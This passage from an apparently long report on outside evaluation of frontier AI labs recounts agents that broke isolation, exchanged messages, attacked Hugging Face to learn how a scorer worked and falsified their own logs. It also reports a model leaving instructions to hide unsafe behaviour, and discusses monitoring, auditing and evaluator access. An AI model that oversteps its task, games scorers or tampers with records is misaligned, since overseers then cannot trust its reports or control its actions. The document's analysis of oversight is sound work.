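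The comparison with a bug bounty is poor because companies that run bug bounties invite testers and set the rules, and these three had not invited Gemini. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether the model behaved well without seeing the records of what it did. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were going beyond their tasks and carrying out actual cyberattacks. Google has a point that a model that stops is less worrying than one that carries on, as Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly did after suspecting that it had reached a real company. But this is a reason to publish the case, since other developers could learn from what made Gemini stop. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI companies not to have disclosed a security lapse, but that lack of disclosure was not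 a sign of better safety.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

The table gives 20 July as the date when OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in, but some staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, one internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the cyber evaluation that later led to the break-in. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken it over at administrator level. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

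OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

All of this came from OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems, but not what OpenAI's monitors had flagged in June. OpenAI's decision to publish these mistakes is good evidence that a developer can be candid about its failures, at least once an incident has become too public to ignore. It is unclear how many similar warnings, if any, led to no visible attack and never appeared in a report.

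### What METR and Redwood Research added

On the same day that OpenAI released its 37-page report, METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page investigation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from May until after the attack, and also addresses security and repairs. But it omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a forum post, criticizes it for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning.

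In the outside investigation, which focused on the agents, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

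The investigators also gave a different account of the motive. According to OpenAI's report, the agents thought Hugging Face might hold material and solutions for their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of making contact with each other. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

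Many agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small false entries. The agents' motive affects the remedy. If they were only looking for an answer key, a developer could hide it better. That would not address agents working together to deceive the scorer and alter the logs, which threatens the evidence that later safety decisions depend on.

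For this work, two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and interviewed nine researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

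The extra visits greatly improved the report. The investigators estimate that their final data covered just over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. Under the original plan, they would have drawn conclusions from a small sample the company had selected.

The agreement with OpenAI covered less than the investigators' access would have let them examine. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions, nearly all of them about the agents. The scope excluded the warnings in May, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how far the breach went, how well the company investigated and whether its repairs would work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff acted, although it has outside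 evidence about the agents' actions.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30 extracts, down from more than 100 in a private version. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that a report with these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". This goes too far, because the investigators disclosed the terms and published unflattering details and an account of the motive that differed from OpenAI's.

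A footnote in the report is more concerning than the redactions. In it, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these considerations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. A statement about what OpenAI redacted would not help readers detect any softer wording that resulted.

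The investigators' reliance on AI agents was another limitation, one mostly unrelated to OpenAI's terms. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They could have tested for this with another developer's model, but they would have needed OpenAI's permission to send it the transcripts.

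### Employees who talk to outsiders

METR's main technical contact at OpenAI for this investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the dismissals, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their messages to disappear.

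OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

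The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, in conversation but not in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

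Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, perhaps because that would reveal more of it, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be an inconvenient critic. A company is entitled to protect the designs of its models, which are valuable to competitors. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, though they look bad here.

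Most of OpenAI's staff know that three colleagues who worked with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but they may not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a cautious employee will tell METR less and withhold even things that OpenAI would have been happy to share. The company has said that it encourages internal criticism and remains committed to embedding external assessors, and the researchers' fear that it will use the dismissals to pull back from METR may prove wrong.

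Clearer rules would help with part of this problem. In its agreement with METR, Anthropic told employees to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. With such a list, employees know what to leave out, and an outside investigator could check a dismissal against it if the company let them see the evidence.

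## Outside testing at the developer's invitation

METR and Redwood Research could read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. Other outsiders usually also need the developer's permission to examine a frontier model closely. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in late 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and developers gave only a few early or privileged access. Government testers such as AISI also rely mostly on invitations.

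### From invitation to publication

A developer that invites outsiders to test a model before release chooses the evaluator, and that choice largely determines what gets tested. If it invites only specialists in cyberattacks, their findings won't cover biology. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had ongoing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. The public therefore tends to know least about the companies most reluctant to allow outside testing.

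The two sides then negotiate a confidentiality agreement. Its terms are rarely public, so if two evaluators reached different conclusions about M and a rival model, readers would not know whether the evaluators had worked under very different restrictions.

The developer and the evaluator also agree on the scope of the testing. Evaluators mostly test what a model can do and, increasingly, how it tends to behave. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Readers therefore can't learn from a good result for M whether the company properly supervises its own use of M.

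The developer decides which version of M the evaluator sees, and an early version may be weaker than the one it releases. It also sets the testing period, which usually ends by a launch date it chooses. Some evaluators have had less than a week before release, and others more than 20 working days. A short period can rule out some kinds of test. Astra, for example, needed about 41 hours to break into the official release of a browser. In three days, the time Apollo had for Astra, an evaluator could complete only one such run unless the developer supplied enough computing power to run several at once. Evaluators also lose time when a developer updates the model partway through, which invalidates earlier results, or switches to a weaker version without notice because its servers are busy.

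After the tests, the developer usually reads the evaluator's draft. The developer may catch mistakes and has a legitimate interest in removing secrets, but it may also ask for changes that make M look safer. The agreement determines whether the evaluator can publish its own account or readers see only the developer's summary in the system card.

### What each level of access can support

With black-box access, evaluators can only send a model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights. Evaluators could also read internal documents or interview staff without having any deep access to the model.

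| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The public version refused these dangerous requests | M lacks the knowledge to answer them |
| A version without safeguards | M can do at least this much when it does not refuse | The safeguards on the public version work |
| Visible reasoning | M wrote that it was in a test in half the runs | M did not recognise the test in the other half |
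| Fine-tuning (extra training by the evaluator) | This amount of extra training did not uncover a hidden ability | No amount of training would uncover one |
| Internal documents | The company's conclusion follows from the evidence it recorded | Staff did what the documents describe |
| Staff interviews | This employee's account matches the company's written answers | The company has no models that the employee doesn't know about |

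Deeper access cannot always replace shallower access. An evaluator who wants to know how well M's filters work needs the public version with the filters on, and would learn little about them from the weights. In late 2025, however, the usual problem was too little access. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer trained the model.

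### The terms that eight developers offered

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' terms for letting outsiders test a recent model. It relied partly on the companies' answers to a survey. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max.

| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Who controlled publication | Tests finished before broad internal use? |
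|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Queries to early versions | Not stated | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version without refusals or filters | Two to three weeks | Evaluators, with OpenAI's approval for tests before release | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind's staff, who wrote the reports | Not stated |
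| xAI, Grok 4 | A version without refusals or filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version without refusals or filters | Not stated | Evaluators, without approval, once the model was public | Yes |

OpenAI named nine outside testers, including METR, Apollo, AISI and CAISI. It let evaluators check the facts in its summaries of their work, but it had the final say over the system card's text. That control matters less for METR, which published its own full report on GPT-5, than for a tester whose findings appear only in the card. Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran after GPT-5's release, though by then customers were already using it.

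The outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company. The results could still influence the public release, but they came too late to prevent any harm from the first weeks of internal use.

xAI offered some of the best terms in the table, including the longest access. But it didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them whether they really had five weeks or what they found. Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. That tester may be independent of Z.ai, though not of the Chinese state. Brundage and colleagues wrote two months later that they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. They may simply not have known about Z.ai's arrangement, which would show how little of this testing is visible even to specialists.

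The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has since ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the variety of outside testers it worked with. OpenAI has also begun to review models before internal use, but it runs that review itself. Google, which had not named its testers, and Meta, which had reported no outside testing, both gave METR access to internal models in early 2026.

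### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and said nobody should consider it to have audited either model. Its confidentiality agreements gave it neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform a release decision. The GPT-4 testers could not fine-tune the model and never saw the final version, which had improved in ways relevant to what they were testing.

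In 2025 METR took on a more ambitious review. Anthropic had drafted a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, and on 20 August it gave a small METR team the unredacted draft. The team also received an internal critique of the draft and sample data from earlier tests, and could talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail.

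METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. A model trained that way might learn to omit such thoughts while still acting on them, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to its intentions. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure on the reasoning during training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

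This is probably the best evidence in METR's record that outside review can improve a developer's work. Anthropic appears to have made an honest mistake, and nobody found it until an outsider asked a second question. METR could hardly have found it by querying the model.

Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, and how much better methods, it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models, and could not publish the answers to its checklist.

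METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It had raised 23 issues in an earlier draft of its review, six of them significant. The final version had 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response.

The second review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, went faster. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, METR sent back its criticisms two weeks later, and Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, the evaluators judged Anthropic's redactions by the same four criteria as in 2025:

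- What kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Was its public reason for the removal a good one?
- Did the redaction strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Did the missing text bear on any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Overall, it judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

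These criteria cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other things it disclosed privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. A company can keep something from the public by leaving it out of the report from the start, and a review of redactions won't catch that.

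METR again agreed with the main conclusion but was more critical of the reasoning. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise artificial scenarios. It also objected to how Anthropic reported its survey of 16 employees about automating entry-level research. According to the report, none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were already in the system card, but METR brought them to wider attention.

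Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of this review. If developers used such vetoes on the harshest reviews, the published ones would give too favourable a picture. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, since people would have noticed if the review never came out. METR ended up rewording only one minor point, so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

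The timing was a more serious weakness. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its review, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release the model. METR writes that it was more confident in its conclusion because those weeks had passed without major incidents, which is reasonable evidence but was not available before the release. Later reviews were also slow to appear. METR published its assessments of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

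Repeated invitations let an evaluator build up knowledge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on the unredacted text and private answers that METR had received for the Opus 4.6 review. A new evaluator would have had to ask for all of this. This history also makes METR harder to replace and gives it more to lose if the invitations stop.

### Four companies on similar terms

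Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.

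The exercise didn't depend on a product launch, so METR could examine models that customers might never see. Because all four companies took part in the same month, METR could also compare them more fairly than if it had tested them months apart. But participation was voluntary, and xAI, which failed the institute's index, did not take part.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use. The public version states that, except where noted, none of the four companies removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR later made a similar statement about the Hugging Face investigation. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is much better than having to trust each company separately.

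### How much assurance an outside test provides

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors may catch mistakes but largely assume the company is honest. At the higher levels, they try to detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What auditors could still miss |
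|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, visible reasoning and a few internal documents | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records and interviews across several teams | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditors repeated them | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
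| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Entirely new methods of evasion |

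In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1 and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report among the first audits to reach it, though they acknowledged that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

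They estimate, with great uncertainty by their own account, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Suppose a level 2 audit cost $2 million and a month's delay to a release cost the developer $500 million in sales. The audit fee would be less than the sales lost in three hours of delay. The fee is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. Staff time, secrecy, the possible delay to a release and the shortage of auditors probably matter more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes.

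The main danger at level 1 is that readers will apply a narrow finding to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine the most visible model and miss a riskier one elsewhere. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even a perfect evaluation of Sol would have missed most of the danger, because nearly all the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model. A model that is safe in a chat window may also be dangerous when many copies of it can message one another.

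METR's four-company assessment had some features of level 2, such as access to internal models and information about how companies used them. But it covered only one month, and the companies could withhold evidence from publication. It seems fairer to place the assessment between the two levels than to say that practice has reached level 2.

### When developers think outside assessment is appropriate

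The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal testing rather than a replacement for it. In its account, outsiders can serve three purposes. They can check the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, which may reveal problems the developer's methods miss. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

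The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, when its safeguards are new, or when a test requires specialised or classified knowledge. It suggests that a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any threshold.

This is a sensible way to use a small number of experts, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far a model is from a threshold. If its staff elicited M's abilities poorly, M would look safe and receive the lighter check. An outsider who only repeated the same tests would probably get the same low scores. The Forum itself warns that reviewers who work from documents see how a safeguard should operate but may not learn how it performs in practice. An evaluator with its own methods could test a few randomly chosen models that look safe to find out how often the developer's tests underestimate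 a model's abilities.

The Forum also wants developers to give assessors only "the minimum information necessary", to protect training data and model weights in particular, and to make assessors prove that they can keep secrets before receiving any. The security concern is real and extends to documents, since detailed descriptions of M's filters could help people get round them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

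But it is hard to know in advance what information is necessary. Before Anthropic answered METR's checklist in 2025, neither side knew that the answer about training pressure was wrong. A strict minimum might have excluded the follow-up question. If the developer decides what counts as necessary, it can also refuse a request without showing that the danger of a leak outweighs the value of the answer.

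Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. This would give the company a reason to explain its refusals. They also propose that evaluators read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or on computers the company controls, so that less of it leaves the company. In October 2026, developers began to agree to access similar to an employee's, which builds on the same idea.

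## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He also wanted the leading developers to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators working on a developer's premises or systems with access to internal information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he named METR as a suitable choice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would admit embedded evaluators.

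Both companies spoke of employee-like access. An employee on a safety team can open a file that nobody thought to mention, ask a colleague what it means and follow up on the answer without needing permission. METR and Redwood Research had little of this freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. In a follow-up report carried by CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Another source said the main difficulty was that judging how dangerous a model is may require the information its company most wants to protect.

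METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report had already faced this problem, because the review depended partly on how the company had trained its models. If an evaluator cannot publish such details, readers have to take its word on whether a model's written reasoning is reliable.

### What the evaluators asked for

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For its assessments, it sought the right to disclose whether a company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

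METR also proposed a method for assessing the worst outcomes that a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. With the training code, an evaluator could check what a model had been rewarded for. In 2025, METR had to ask Anthropic for this information, and Anthropic's first answer was wrong.

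Apollo Research put particular weight on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of their arrangement. For example, an evaluator with this right that reports finding no sabotage can add that it saw only two of a company's ten models. Without that disclosure, readers might assume that it had seen them all.

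The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, has said that it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. That should make its terms easier to compare with those of other evaluators who use the standard. However, a promise to document the conditions does not guarantee that they will meet the standard.

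These proposals would mostly help readers see what is missing from a report, and wouldn't necessarily get the missing evidence published. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued for more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but she wrote in her own name. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

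Her argument is strong for the risk she discusses. An accountant can give a short verdict on a company's books because other accountants broadly agree on what the verdict means. But two competent evaluators could read the same transcripts of an AI agent and disagree about whether it was trying to deceive anyone. If only the first evaluator's conclusion is public, the second has no evidence with which to dispute it, and evaluators learn less about how to make such judgements. The argument is weaker for something like a bioweapons test, where publishing the evidence could help an attacker.

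### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would therefore see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic also wrote that an evaluator should have no equity in the company it evaluates.

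The company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

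METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

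Anthropic gave up its general right to block METR from publishing findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It still had that right earlier in the year, when METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic can now demand only redactions in defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

The exact scope of the withheld information is less clear. An early version of the Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes redactions "covering areas such as" customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The later version says that METR can't see these three kinds of information at all. An evaluator who hasn't seen the information can't judge whether it affects the conclusion, and can only report that something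 was off limits.

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also tested Astra, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic could keep a harsh review from the public. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but whether SecureBio gets either will depend partly on how Anthropic feels about the review.

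Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, whose comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He argues that six people with an employee's access would also receive an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

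Krell is right that six people can't read everything. But in six days, three investigators at OpenAI found a motive for the Hugging Face attack that the company's own report had missed. A small team can therefore discover important things, especially if it can choose where to look, though it is much less able to say that nothing is left to discover.

### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems, though each assessor would receive only what its own evaluation needed. The passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* list model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with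 researchers. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September.

Apollo has the largest clearly described project. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own controls, or those of their successors. They will test four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert controls.
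- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI had published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will be able to query checkpoints and examine training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. It could therefore look for when in training such behaviour first appeared, which would have been hard in the three days it had with Astra.

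In its first assignment, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

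An assessment of only the largest training run could miss a dangerous model elsewhere in the company, as METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did. The largest run is still a sensible place to start, since it may produce the most capable model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that was due to begin in early December. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and can run some of their own tests. They will also see selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

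Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, a field called interpretability. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a team helping to fix a training run is not well placed to tell the public whether the run was safe.

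| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unclear | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
| Staff | Six | Unclear | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Number unclear; OpenAI approves each person |
| Systems opened | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk teams | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Internal workings of models in training | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
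| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Unclear | Staff on an approved list; others only once OpenAI knows | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Approved researchers |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Defined categories, open to public dispute | Anthropic must approve the text | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
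| Publication | Without approval | With approval | Two reports | Some findings as work proceeds | Findings after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Appeal | METR can object in public | Unclear | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of its foundation's board |

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free use of their models.

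### The dispute over access at OpenAI

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

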